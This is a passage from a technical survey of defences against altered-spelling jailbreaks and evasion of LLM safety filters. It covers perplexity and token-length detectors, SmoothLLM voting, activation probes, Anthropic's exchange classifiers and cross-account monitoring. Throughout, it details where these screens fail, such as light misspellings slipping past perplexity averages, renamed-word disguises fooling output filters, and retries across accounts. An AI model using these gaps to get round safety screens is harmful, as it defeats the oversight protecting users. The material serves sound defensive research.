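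The sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible misspellings if each word has at most one edit and keeps its first and last letters. After clustering, most test sentences had fewer than nine possible versions, so a program can run the classifier on all of them and establish for certain whether any allowed misspelling would change its output.

The next table shows average accuracy over six language tasks when an attacker can make one such edit in each word. For the first three classifiers, the last column is an upper limit on accuracy because the search for damaging edits was not exhaustive.

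| Classifier | Plain text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| Trained on random edits | 83.1% | at most 12.2% |
| With Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| With clusters | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The recogniser did much worse here than in its developers' test, where the attacker could change only one or two letters in a sentence. Clustering did far better but lowered the score on unaltered text by ten points. Nguyen and Chen found that it changed "host" to "heart" and "minor" to "mother" in the news item about Alex Trebek. A classifier trained on clustered text can partly adapt to such changes, but it can't recover a distinction that the clusters have removed.

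The guarantee does not cover a missing last letter (as in "fundin"), spaced letters, or two edits in one word, but designers can build clusters for other changes. When attackers could only rearrange the inner letters of each word, clusters designed for this change kept worst-case accuracy at 81.4 per cent, while BERT alone fell to 15.7 per cent or less.

### Models that read characters or bytes

A byte-level model, by contrast, preserves every difference in the text. Its basic vocabulary is the 256 possible byte values, so it has no unknown words, and changing one letter does not alter how it splits the rest of the word.

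Ordinary tokenizers are much less stable. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared five tokenizers at 10 per cent noise and found that character edits changed the sequence of tokens 6 to 10 times as much as word edits did. Some of this difference arises because altering a tenth of the characters affects far more than a tenth of the words. But Altıntaş and colleagues also found that tokenizers with whole-word tokens tended to suffer more from typos than those with smaller pieces.

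Stable units alone do not make a classifier robust. In Pruthi and colleagues' tests, one edit reduced the accuracy of a character-based classifier from 70.3 to 32.6 per cent, while that of a word-based one fell only from 79.2 to 58.6 per cent. The word-based classifier treats nearly all misspellings of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, but each one is a different input to the character-based classifier, so the attacker has more chances to find one that works. Gao and colleagues had found the character-based classifier more robust on emails, but their program did not search every possible misspelling.

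Large models with ordinary tokenizers may gain less from a switch to characters. *Broken Tokens?* found that splitting text into single characters lowered Qwen2.5 7B's scores by only 3.6 points on Chinese general-knowledge questions and 2.0 on maths. This shows that the model tolerates unusual splits, but not that it tolerates misspellings, because the characters themselves were unaltered.

Reading by character or byte also makes the input longer, so "funding" takes seven units instead of one. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* proposes keeping the usual tokens but adding information about their spelling, using up to 16 bytes per token and the position of each byte. This adds very little computation. The tokenizer will still split an altered word differently, but the model at least receives the letters of each piece. None of these results measures how well a byte-level filter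 handles altered harmful messages, so they are not enough reason to replace a working filter.

### Training a filter on altered text

Developers can add altered examples to the training data, or calculate which small changes would most increase the model's errors and train the model on them. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes both approaches.

Adding altered film reviews to the training data hardly helped against an attacker who searched for the most damaging edit. Pruthi and colleagues noticed that the classifiers learned the altered training examples well but failed when the attacker misspelled other words. Training on altered text helps more against random changes, such as the look-alike characters in Eger and colleagues' test. Some of that benefit may extend to kinds of changes not used in training, since *When Is Noise Response Universal?* reports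 that training on word-level noise protected a model against character noise as well as training on character noise did.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small guard classifier of the same name, for Russian and English, trained on eight kinds of altered text. The developers altered harmless examples as well as harmful ones so that the guard would not learn to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of harm. Where possible, they paired each harmful example with a harmless one on a similar subject, for instance drugs with pharmacology. The table compares the guard with three others on Russian requests.

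| Guard | Harmless flagged, plain | Harmless flagged, altered | Harmful missed, plain | Harmful missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6B | 2% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 0.6B | 7% | 12% | 14% | 21% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, 0.6B | 3% | 5% | 12% | 31% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 3% | 5% | 8% | 15% |

Among the three guards of the same size, HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest altered harmful requests. The much larger Qwen3Guard missed slightly more but raised fewer than half as many false alarms. It also took about ten times as long per request. The comparison favours HiveTraceGuard-Pro because its developers wrote the test requests and used them to guide development.

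The rise in its false alarms from 2 to 13 per cent also overstates the effect of spelling, because most of the plain harmless requests had no altered version. Oblakov and colleagues report a fairer comparison on 795 requests, for which the average F1 over the safe and unsafe classes fell from 0.952 in plain form to 0.866 after alteration.

The guard had trained on five of the eight changes in this test. The other three were all capitals, all lower case and informal rewriting. The guard raised the most false alarms, 26 per cent, on text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, even though it had trained on that change.

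Training on altered text can have only a small effect on how well a classifier handles ordinary text. Górski and colleagues trained three Polish classifiers with and without altered examples and tested them on unaltered prompts. With the altered examples, macro F1 rose from 0.601 to 0.611 for the best classifier and from 0.158 to 0.211 for another, but fell from 0.282 to 0.269 for the third. Rule-based cleaning still helped their finished classifier, so training does not replace it.

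### Safety training that does not depend on one signal

Developers could add altered requests to a language model's safety training in the same way, but they can't list every alteration. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead train the model to keep refusing when part of its refusal mechanism fails. As in Bin Safi's experiment, removing a single direction from a model's internal values can stop it refusing. They found that jailbreaks also weaken this direction. Their method repeats three steps, ten times in all:

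1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model refusing.
2. Remove that direction and all those found earlier from the model's internal values while it processes harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway, and to answer harmless ones much as it did before.

If the columns of a matrix *Q* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything found so far, the second step replaces each internal state *h* with

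*h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

The model therefore has to learn a new way to refuse in each round. After training, Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from Llama 3 8B, and it gave harmful answers to only 1 per cent of requests. The figure was 97 per cent when they had removed only the latest direction in each round of training.

The training data were ordinary prompts, without altered spelling. When every vowel was removed from 200 harmful requests, the attack succeeded in 35 of 1,000 attempts (3.5 per cent) across the five original models and in one of 1,000 (0.1 per cent) after training. This is weak evidence of protection because the starting rate was so low. More than half of the original successes came from one model, Llama 3 8B.

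Repeated random character noise was a harder test. With 7,200 tries per request, the share of requests on which the attack succeeded fell from 98 to 14 per cent for Llama 2 7B and from 82 to 12 per cent for Gemma 2 2B. An automatic judge scored the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but its mistakes are unlikely to explain falls this large. Other defences that did not train on altered text also helped, and one of them, DeepRefusal, reduced Gemma's rate to 8 per cent.

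The models answered fewer harmless requests, mainly those that resemble harmful ones. Averaged over the five models, the share answered dropped from 92 to 80 per cent for these requests, but only from 98 to 97 per cent for ordinary ones. Coalson and Hong did not test harmless requests with altered spelling, so some of the improvement could come from the models refusing odd text in general.

### Choosing a remedy

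A team can estimate whether a remedy is worthwhile from two measurements: *c*, the accuracy it costs on ordinary text, and *g*, the accuracy it gains on altered text. If all errors are equally bad, the remedy pays off when the share of altered messages is greater than

*c* / (*c* + *g*)

In the film-review test, the recogniser that replaced unknown words with "a" lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on unaltered text and raised it by 29.2 points on text with a carefully chosen edit. It therefore raises overall accuracy if more than about 6 per cent of messages contain such an edit. Clustering lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on unaltered text and raised it by at least 64.7 points on text with edits in every word, so its threshold is at most 14 per cent.

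Few services receive that much altered text. If 1 per cent of messages are altered, the recogniser is worth using only when an error on an altered message is at least about 7 times as bad as an error on an ordinary one. For clustering, it must be at least about 15 times as bad. These figures come from other tasks, so a team should repeat the calculation with its own filter and messages.

If the team can retrain its filter, it should start with training on altered text, since this barely hurts performance on ordinary text. It should alter harmless and harmful examples in the same ways and keep at least one kind of change out of training, to test how the filter handles something new. If a good corrector exists for the language, it is the better choice when the team can't retrain the filter, or when the filter still fails after testers search for damaging edits. Clustering makes sense only when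 its guarantee covers the likely edits and missing them would do serious harm.

For the model that answers requests, the team should strengthen the safety training and, as with normalisation, usually leave the user's text alone.

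## Flagging abnormal text and voting over altered copies

Correctors and normalisers have to work out what the sender meant to write. An operator can avoid this step by flagging messages that look statistically odd. With a language model, the operator can also make several copies of a request, alter each one slightly, and check whether the model still answers them.

### Characters per token

Altered words break into many short tokens, so a message's average token length roughly indicates how much of it someone has altered. This average, called characters per token, is the number of characters, including spaces, divided by the number of tokens. Calculating it takes almost no extra computation, because a language model has to split its input into tokens anyway.

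A tokenizer might store each word, with the space before it, as one token in the sentence "The new shop on our street needs funding."

| Version | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41 | 9 | 4.6 |
| Every letter spaced | 67 | 34 | 2.0 |
| Only "funding" spaced | 47 | 15 | 3.1 |
| "fudning", split into f, ud, ning | 41 | 11 | 3.7 |
| One look-alike letter, "funding" split into four | 41 | 12 | 3.4 |

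In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) tested a filter of this kind on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections. They rewrote each prompt in five ways: in Base64, in binary code, backwards, with every letter shifted three places along the alphabet, and with digits replacing nine letters of the alphabet. For each of four tokenizers, they chose the cut-off that best separated the original prompts from the rewritten ones. The cut-offs lay between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, and the filter sorted 99.1 to 99.9 per cent of the texts correctly. One 613-character passage made 128 tokens in plain English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 after the letter shift (2.1 characters per token).

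The results slightly overstate the filter's accuracy, because Zychlinski and Kainan chose the cut-offs on the same texts they scored. They give no false positive rate, but it can be estimated from their figures. For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical on four of the five rewritings, very likely because the filter caught practically all of those texts and made its mistakes on the ordinary prompts, which were the same each time. If so, it wrongly flagged about 0.4 per cent of ordinary prompts with Llama 3.2's tokenizer and about 1.2 per cent with Gemma 3's.

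All five rewritings change the whole message. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test spaced letters, look-alikes or light misspelling, and their cut-offs would flag only the fully spaced sentence in the table. If a sender spaces out only the word that matters, the message stays above the cut-offs and is not flagged.

Zychlinski and Kainan suggest sliding a short window along the text to catch such cases. In a window of five tokens, the spaced letters of "funding" average 2.0 characters per token, which is low enough to flag. The lowest average in any window around "fudning" is 3.0, which still passes. But a date such as "3/12/26" averages 1.4 if the tokenizer splits it at the slashes, so the window would flag it too. They show the window working on one mixed text and report no error rates.

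The method also can't handle Chinese and Arabic on its own, because even unaltered text in these languages has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, to recognise such text and separate it. They leave altered Chinese and Arabic out of the study, so this filter would not protect a Chinese service from the decomposed characters that misled Wang and colleagues' models.

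### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens it is

exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | the tokens before it))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Nonsense scores far higher, because the model gives almost every token in it a much lower probability.

Filters based on perplexity date from 2023, when researchers had just found that a program could search for a string of gibberish that made many models comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter against these optimised suffixes. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set, so that the filter would flag only unusual text and leave all the plain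 requests to the model's safety training. It caught nearly every request with a suffix, whether it scored the whole text or windows of ten tokens.

Averaged over five models, the whole-text version of the filter also flagged 6.3 per cent of ordinary instructions, and the windowed version flagged 8.9 per cent, with a range of 2.5 to 16 per cent. Jain and colleagues call losing one harmless request in ten "untenable" and suggest passing flagged requests to other defences instead of discarding them.

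Light misspelling may escape a perplexity filter because perplexity is an average over the whole message. Suppose a typo replaces one token with three, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, while every other token has a probability of 1 in 20. In a message of nine tokens, the perplexity rises from 20 to 58. In a message of 100 tokens, it rises only to about 22, and no usable threshold would separate that from normal variation. A sender who misspells two or three words in a long request is therefore unlikely to be flagged.

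Short messages have the opposite problem, because a single typo can raise their perplexity to the level of an attack. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, and that doubling the last letter raises it to 1,045. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an earlier finding that nearly 90 per cent of texts with optimised suffixes score above 1,000.

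Attackers have also moved on to requests in fluent prose, such as role play. Pratap and colleagues ran 100 of these through a perplexity filter at five thresholds, and it flagged none. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, likewise finds that perplexity detection works only on unreadable suffixes.

Work on detecting AI-written text suggests a way to make averaged scores steadier, though it helps less here than one might hope. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) note that a few edited tokens with extreme scores can outweigh the evidence from the rest of a document. They limited how far any one token could pull the average. When human passages replaced a fifth of each machine-written text at random places, this raised one detector's success rate from 59 to 86 per cent, at a target false positive rate of 5 per cent.

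But their detectors are meant to ignore odd tokens, while an anomaly filter has to notice them. In a filter, the same limit would keep a single typo from getting a four-word message flagged, but it would also discard much of the evidence of tampering in a longer one.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, and senders have deliberately altered 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the altered messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct.

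The false positive rate matters much more here than the detection rate. Catching all 1,000 altered messages instead of 950 would hardly change the proportion. In the next table, detection stays at 95 per cent and the false positive rate varies.

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
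| 6.3% | 950 | 62,937 | 1.5% |

The last row uses the average rate that Jain and colleagues measured for whole texts. The estimated rates for *Broken-Token* fall above and below the rate in the middle row, and they come from tidy collections of English prompts. Even a correct alarm shows only that someone altered the text, and on a social network that person may well be a teacher writing about sex education.

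With numbers like these, blocking on the flag alone makes sense only where altered text is common or where harmless users almost never produce it, as with Tags-block characters outside flag emoji. Elsewhere, the flag is more useful for choosing which messages get a slower check. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the operator would have to send 10,940 messages in a million to a stronger classifier, which is manageable, and nobody would lose a message because of a typo. Often the operator need only normalise the flagged text and screen it again.

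### Who gets flagged

A filter with an overall false positive rate of 1 per cent can have a much higher rate for some people. Suppose 2 per cent of harmless messages contain pasted code, and the filter flags 30 per cent of those and 0.4 per cent of the others. The overall rate is still about 1 per cent, but programmers receive 60 per cent of the false alarms.

The split is invented, but two papers support its direction. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause many false positives. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon to the list.

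Hurried typists, people with dyslexia and people writing in a second language probably also get flagged more often, since their spelling and phrasing are harder for a model to predict. How much more often is unclear, because Jain and colleagues report false alarms by model rather than by kind of writer, and Zychlinski and Kainan don't report them at all.

These errors also affect some people more often than others. A person with dyslexia may write in a way that triggers the filter every day. If the operator counts flags per account to find persistent evaders, that person will look like one. A team should therefore measure the false positive rate separately for each group it can sample, set separate thresholds for code and for each language, and be wary of any penalty that grows with the number of flags.

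### Voting over altered copies

In 2023, optimised suffixes inspired another defence as well. The suffixes turned out to be fragile, so that changing a few of their characters usually stopped them from working. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, used this fragility as follows:

1. Make *N* copies of the request and change a random *q* per cent of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
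3. Have a judge, such as a list of refusal phrases or a second model, decide whether each answer is harmful.
4. Take a majority vote, with a tie counting as harmless, and return one of the answers that agree with it.

Without a defence, the suffixes succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to the open model Vicuna and 51 per cent of requests to Llama 2. When the defence replaced characters at random and used more than six copies, both rates fell below 1 per cent. Using only two copies, with a tenth of the characters changed, cut the rates to 14 per cent for Vicuna and 3 per cent for Llama 2.

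The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, which depends on an assumption about the suffix. Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k*-unstable if it fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change, and works otherwise. Let the whole request have *m* characters, of which *s* belong to the suffix, and let the defence change *M* characters in each copy. If every replacement differs from the character it replaces, the chance that one copy is safe is the chance that at least *k* of the *M* changes land in the suffix:

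α = Σ C(*s*, *i*) × C(*m* − *s*, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*), summed from *i* = *k* to the smaller of *M* and *s*

The vote succeeds if at least half the copies are safe, which has the probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) × α^*t* × (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2, rounded up, to *N*

On Llama 2, the average request had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing a tenth of the characters alters 16, about nine of them in the suffix. If eight changes to the suffix are enough to make it fail, α is about 0.79, and a vote over ten copies succeeds about 99 per cent of the time.

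The vote amplifies whatever a single copy tends to do, so it can perform worse than a single altered copy. If each copy is safe 30 per cent of the time, the same vote over ten copies succeeds only 15 per cent of the time.

Even optimised suffixes do not quite meet the assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed increasing numbers of characters in suffixes aimed at two models with 7 billion parameters, and found that the success rate declined gradually and never reached zero. For Llama 2 with random replacements, they fitted the curve

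success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

They propose a weaker guarantee, in which a suffix may still work with a probability of up to ε after *k* or more changes. According to the curve, keeping ε at 5 per cent takes six changes. This guarantee is more realistic, but it applies to a single suffix, while the curve is an average over many. A suffix that is tougher than average could have a much higher than 5 per cent chance of still working after six changes, and an attacker would naturally keep such suffixes.

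### Requests that survive the noise

The guarantee doesn't cover role-play scenarios or misspelled requests. Both are written in readable language and have no fragile suffix to break, so they keep their meaning after a tenth of their characters are randomly changed.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, compared several defences against suffixes and against fluent requests reworded by an attacking language model. The table gives the share of requests for which the attack succeeded and each model's accuracy on a harmless instruction-following test.

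| Model and measure | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, suffixes | 95.2% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Vicuna 7B, fluent requests | 98% | 96% | 52% |
| Vicuna 7B, accuracy | 38.1% | 37.7% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, suffixes | 19.4% | 0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fluent requests | 32% | 32% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy | 61.6% | 61.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fluent requests | 56% | 42% | 34% |
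| GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy | 63.2% | 62.5% | 44.0% |

SmoothLLM reduced the success of fluent requests by between a quarter and a half, but two of the three models lost about half their accuracy on harmless instructions. This loss is unsurprising, since changing a tenth of the characters damages about half of all seven-letter words, and the user receives an answer to one of the damaged copies.

Lin and colleagues were testing their own rival method, so the comparison may not show SmoothLLM at its best. Their method rewrites each damaged copy in fluent language before the model answers it, and if the vote favours answering, the user gets an answer to the original text. With the best version of this method, Qwen2.5 kept an accuracy of 58.0 per cent, and fluent requests succeeded 10 per cent of the time.

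Pratap and colleagues' results are worse for SmoothLLM. They ran their 100 fluent requests on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, with SmoothLLM making ten copies of each request and changing a tenth of the characters. The average success rate was 13.3 per cent without the defence and 15.2 per cent with it. Four of the models refused every request without the defence. On Phi-4, success rose from 24 to 38 per cent, and Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise damaged the familiar wording that the model had learned to refuse. This would be mismatched generalisation caused by the defence's own changes to the spelling.

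The explanation is plausible, but one model's rise is weak evidence for it. The study compared 30 combinations of model and defence without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one or two should look significant by chance. The attack success rate on Gemma also rose from 0 to 5 per cent with the perplexity filter. A filter can only block requests, so it can't have caused that rise, and the rates must vary by a few points between runs. Pratap and colleagues predict that more noise would widen the gap on models like Phi-4, and checking that prediction would be a better test of the explanation.

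Voting also takes a lot of compute, because ten copies need ten answers for every message, including harmless ones. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM works better with a guard model as the judge than with a list of phrases, but running this second model adds more compute. Robey and colleagues noticed that heavy noise also produces confused replies, which some simple judges count as jailbreaks.

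None of these evaluations included respelled requests, and the vote might do better on those than the results on fluent prose suggest. A spelling found by repeated random noise may be fragile, working only because of the exact tokens it produces. The model would then refuse most of the altered copies, just as with a suffix. But if the model mishandles that whole kind of spelling, most of the copies will succeed and the request will pass the vote. A team could test this by changing a few more characters in spellings that have already worked against its model and counting how many still work.

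## Combining screens and limiting repeated attempts

No screen described so far catches every class of change, so most operators need several. An extra screen is useful if it catches messages the others miss, but it also adds false alarms and computing time. For example, voting over ten altered copies means generating ten answers per message. A probe needs far less computation because it reuses calculations the answering model already makes.

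### Probes and ordinary typing errors

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces at every token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

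David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that a probe can handle typos much worse than the model does, even though it relies on the model's internal representation of the message. They trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to tell malicious messages, such as jailbreaks, harmful requests and scams, from harmless ones. The 168,440 texts came from 29 public collections, and the probe read only the last token of each message. For the test, they added ordinary typing errors to both malicious and harmless messages: a wrong key in the last word, a misplaced capital, a full stop for a question mark. They altered an average of 3.3 characters per message.

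At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the probe caught 97.4 per cent of the malicious messages in their original form and 85.4 per cent of those with errors. The errors therefore raised the number of missed messages from 26 to 146 per 1,000. The 85.4 per cent already allows for a threshold reset on the altered text, so adjusting the threshold does not solve the problem. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, detection fell much less, from 99.5 to 96.7 per cent.

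The damage is large because it is concentrated in one place. The activations at each position depend on the token there and on information from earlier tokens. A typo changes the token itself, which rotated the activations at that position by 43 to 56 degrees on average in the three models that David and colleagues examined. The later tokens are intact, and their activations depend on many tokens besides the mistyped one, so the disturbance fell below 15 per cent of its original size within about ten tokens.

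A wrong key ten tokens before the end turned the final activations by only 5 degrees, while a changed punctuation mark at the end turned them by 8 to 26 degrees, depending on the mark. For comparison, the final activations of two different prompts were about 35 degrees apart. The probe read the position closest to most of the test's errors. A small neural network reading the same position did no better than the linear probe, losing 12.5 points.

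These angles come from typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. The study did not test spaced letters or look-alike characters, which usually split a word into more tokens.

### Three ways to steady a probe

David and colleagues compared three remedies: reading many positions, reading a little later, and training on typos. The table shows how many percentage points of detection each probe lost at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The last column shows the results of a stress test with a wrong keystroke in every second word.

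| What the probe reads | Errors mostly near the end | Errors throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Last token, after training on typos | 3.7 | not reported |
| End of a short added text | 0.6 | not reported |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Strongest signals among all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

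To let the probe read at a later point, the system has the model process a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message. The probe reads the end of that text, where the disturbance from typos has mostly died away, and the system then discards the text so it can't influence the answer. This probe missed about 14 of every 1,000 malicious messages with typos, compared with 62 for the one trained on typos. It also did slightly better on plain text, and its developers don't have to guess which errors people will make. Processing the extra text took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds when the server handled 32 at once.

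When errors are spread through the whole message, no part of the text is error-free. Probes that take a plain average over tokens do worst, because damaged tokens count as much as intact ones. Probes that can give some positions more weight still lost nearly 4 points, though few people make that many typing errors. The same errors can sometimes weaken the model's own safety training too. In 294 comparisons on malicious requests, with light or heavy errors, 15 refusals turned into answers and 12 answers into refusals.

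Unfamiliar material was a bigger problem than typos. When David and colleagues trained probes on 28 of the collections and tested them on the one left out, accuracy fell from over 99 per cent to between 77 and 82 per cent. On the seven collections that contained both kinds of message, the last-token probe caught only 39 per cent of malicious messages at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, even without added typos. The added text raised this to 47 per cent. Typos lowered detection by 4.5 points with the added text and 3.5 points without it, so in this harder test the added text improved detection but did not protect against typos. A team should test a probe on its own users' messages before it works on handling typos.

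### Judging the request and the answer together

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it generates their training examples from a written set of rules. The original version had one classifier for the request and another for the answer, and the second had no access to the request.

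This left a gap for disguised answers. Suppose a chat service must not reveal how films end, and a user asks for an ending with every character renamed as a vegetable. The output filter receives a story in which the carrot leaves the onion, which breaks no rule. Only the request shows that the story is a film's ending. An output filter can recognise some disguises, such as Base64, without seeing the request, but not code words that were agreed there.

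In the new system, which Anthropic described in January 2026, an exchange classifier first checks the request, then keeps checking the request and answer together as the model writes. This also helps when someone splits a request into harmless-looking pieces, because the model often reassembles them at the start of its answer.

On its own, the exchange classifier took 50 per cent more computing than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a screen that uses less computing in front of it. If running the large classifier on every exchange takes 1 unit of computing, a first stage that takes a third of a unit and passes on 10 per cent of exchanges brings the total to 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43. The final system's first stage is a linear probe, which takes almost no computing and passes on 5.5 per cent of exchanges, so the total is about 0.055. For those exchanges, the system bases its verdict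 on the probe's and the classifier's scores, weighted nearly equally.

Paid testers tried to break each system. In the table, a serious attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
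| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less, but its gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious attacks on average, but would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests. Still, in an estimated 1,700 hours of trying, no tester found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions.

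Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1 per cent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 per cent for the first version. It also reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, down from 0.38 per cent for that version. But a rebuilt system of the old design, shown in the table's first row, had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of the drop probably comes from something other than the new architecture.

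Cunningham and colleagues do not report how often the system refuses harmless messages with altered spelling. The probe smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, which should dampen the effect of a single typo, as averaging over 16 tokens did for David and colleagues. Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output, but the results with ordinary typos are a reason to test that claim for each probe.

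### When two layers share a gap

If two screens each miss 10 per cent of altered messages and their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent get past both. If the same messages fool both, the second screen adds nothing. In general, when each screen misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that gets past both is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 10 per cent, a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint miss rate from 1 to 2.8 per cent, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5 per cent.

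Altered spelling tends to make different classifiers miss the same text. Two classifiers with the same tokenizer receive the same broken tokens, and two trained on clean text have not learned to handle altered spellings. If one cleaning program prepares the text for both, any character it misses reaches both. Layers that use other evidence do not have this problem, which is why sender reputation and link checks could catch most of the phishing emails with invisible characters.

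Cunningham and colleagues looked for such overlap in about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. The probe and the external classifier agreed less about which exchanges were suspicious than two external classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with the external classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights for this combination using the same exchanges they tested it on, but equal weights did almost as well.

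A second classifier from another company may not fail independently of the first. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from different vendors gave the same wrong answer in most cases where both were wrong. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studies seven defences around one model, including a guard classifier and two probes. If these defences fail together, the cause might be the shared model, requests that are hard for any defence, or a judge that makes the same mistake about all of them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes a similar seven-layer stack in which the pair of layers that seemed linked changed with the method of labelling answers, so the researchers could not identify a cause.

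When layers run in sequence, a message that the first stage lets through never reaches the second. The first stage should therefore flag generously. A flag only triggers a second check, so this stage can use the looser threshold, at which typos lowered the performance of David and colleagues' probe by 2.8 points instead of 12.0.

Tests of a whole stack can also mislead. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) describes 17 tests that ran one after another from the same internet address. Some sent several requests, and the limit on requests blocked tests meant for other defences. A tester who saw only the blocked requests would have credited the wrong layer. Testing each layer alone before testing the stack, and logging which layer stopped each message, reduces this risk.

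### Users who keep trying

Even a good combination of screens can fail on any try, and a screen that judges each message separately lets the sender keep trying. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that sustained automated search got past strong screens of this kind, and recommends monitoring across many interactions. An operator can limit attempts per account, link similar requests, or always give the same text the same verdict. The published evidence is strongest for linking similar requests, and there is some for fixed verdicts, but none of the studies discussed here measured the effect of a per-account limit on respelled requests.

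At a 0.5 per cent chance of success per try, a limit of 20 tries keeps the sender's overall chance to about 10 per cent, but someone who opens ten accounts has 200 tries and a 63 per cent chance. How well the limit works therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), a study of harmful tasks split among several users, similarly concludes that if a service cannot tell who is working together, even an ideal defender can't keep both wrongful refusals and successful attacks low against people who retry. The service needs another way to link these users, or accounts and retries that cost something.

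A monitor can link similar requests even when they come from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built one in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. It turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and groups the request with similar earlier ones. If the request or its group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the group's most suspicious members together and decides whether to refuse.

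The researchers split each cyberattack among several accounts and hid the attacks in 100 times as much harmless traffic. At a false positive rate of 1.47 per cent, the monitor detected 65.8 per cent of the attacks, compared with 55 per cent for the best ordinary monitor. Its advantage shrinks when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. The monitor also caught jailbreaks, which it was not designed to detect, because testers reused variants of the same attack under new user names. It added almost no delay to about 99 per cent of requests.

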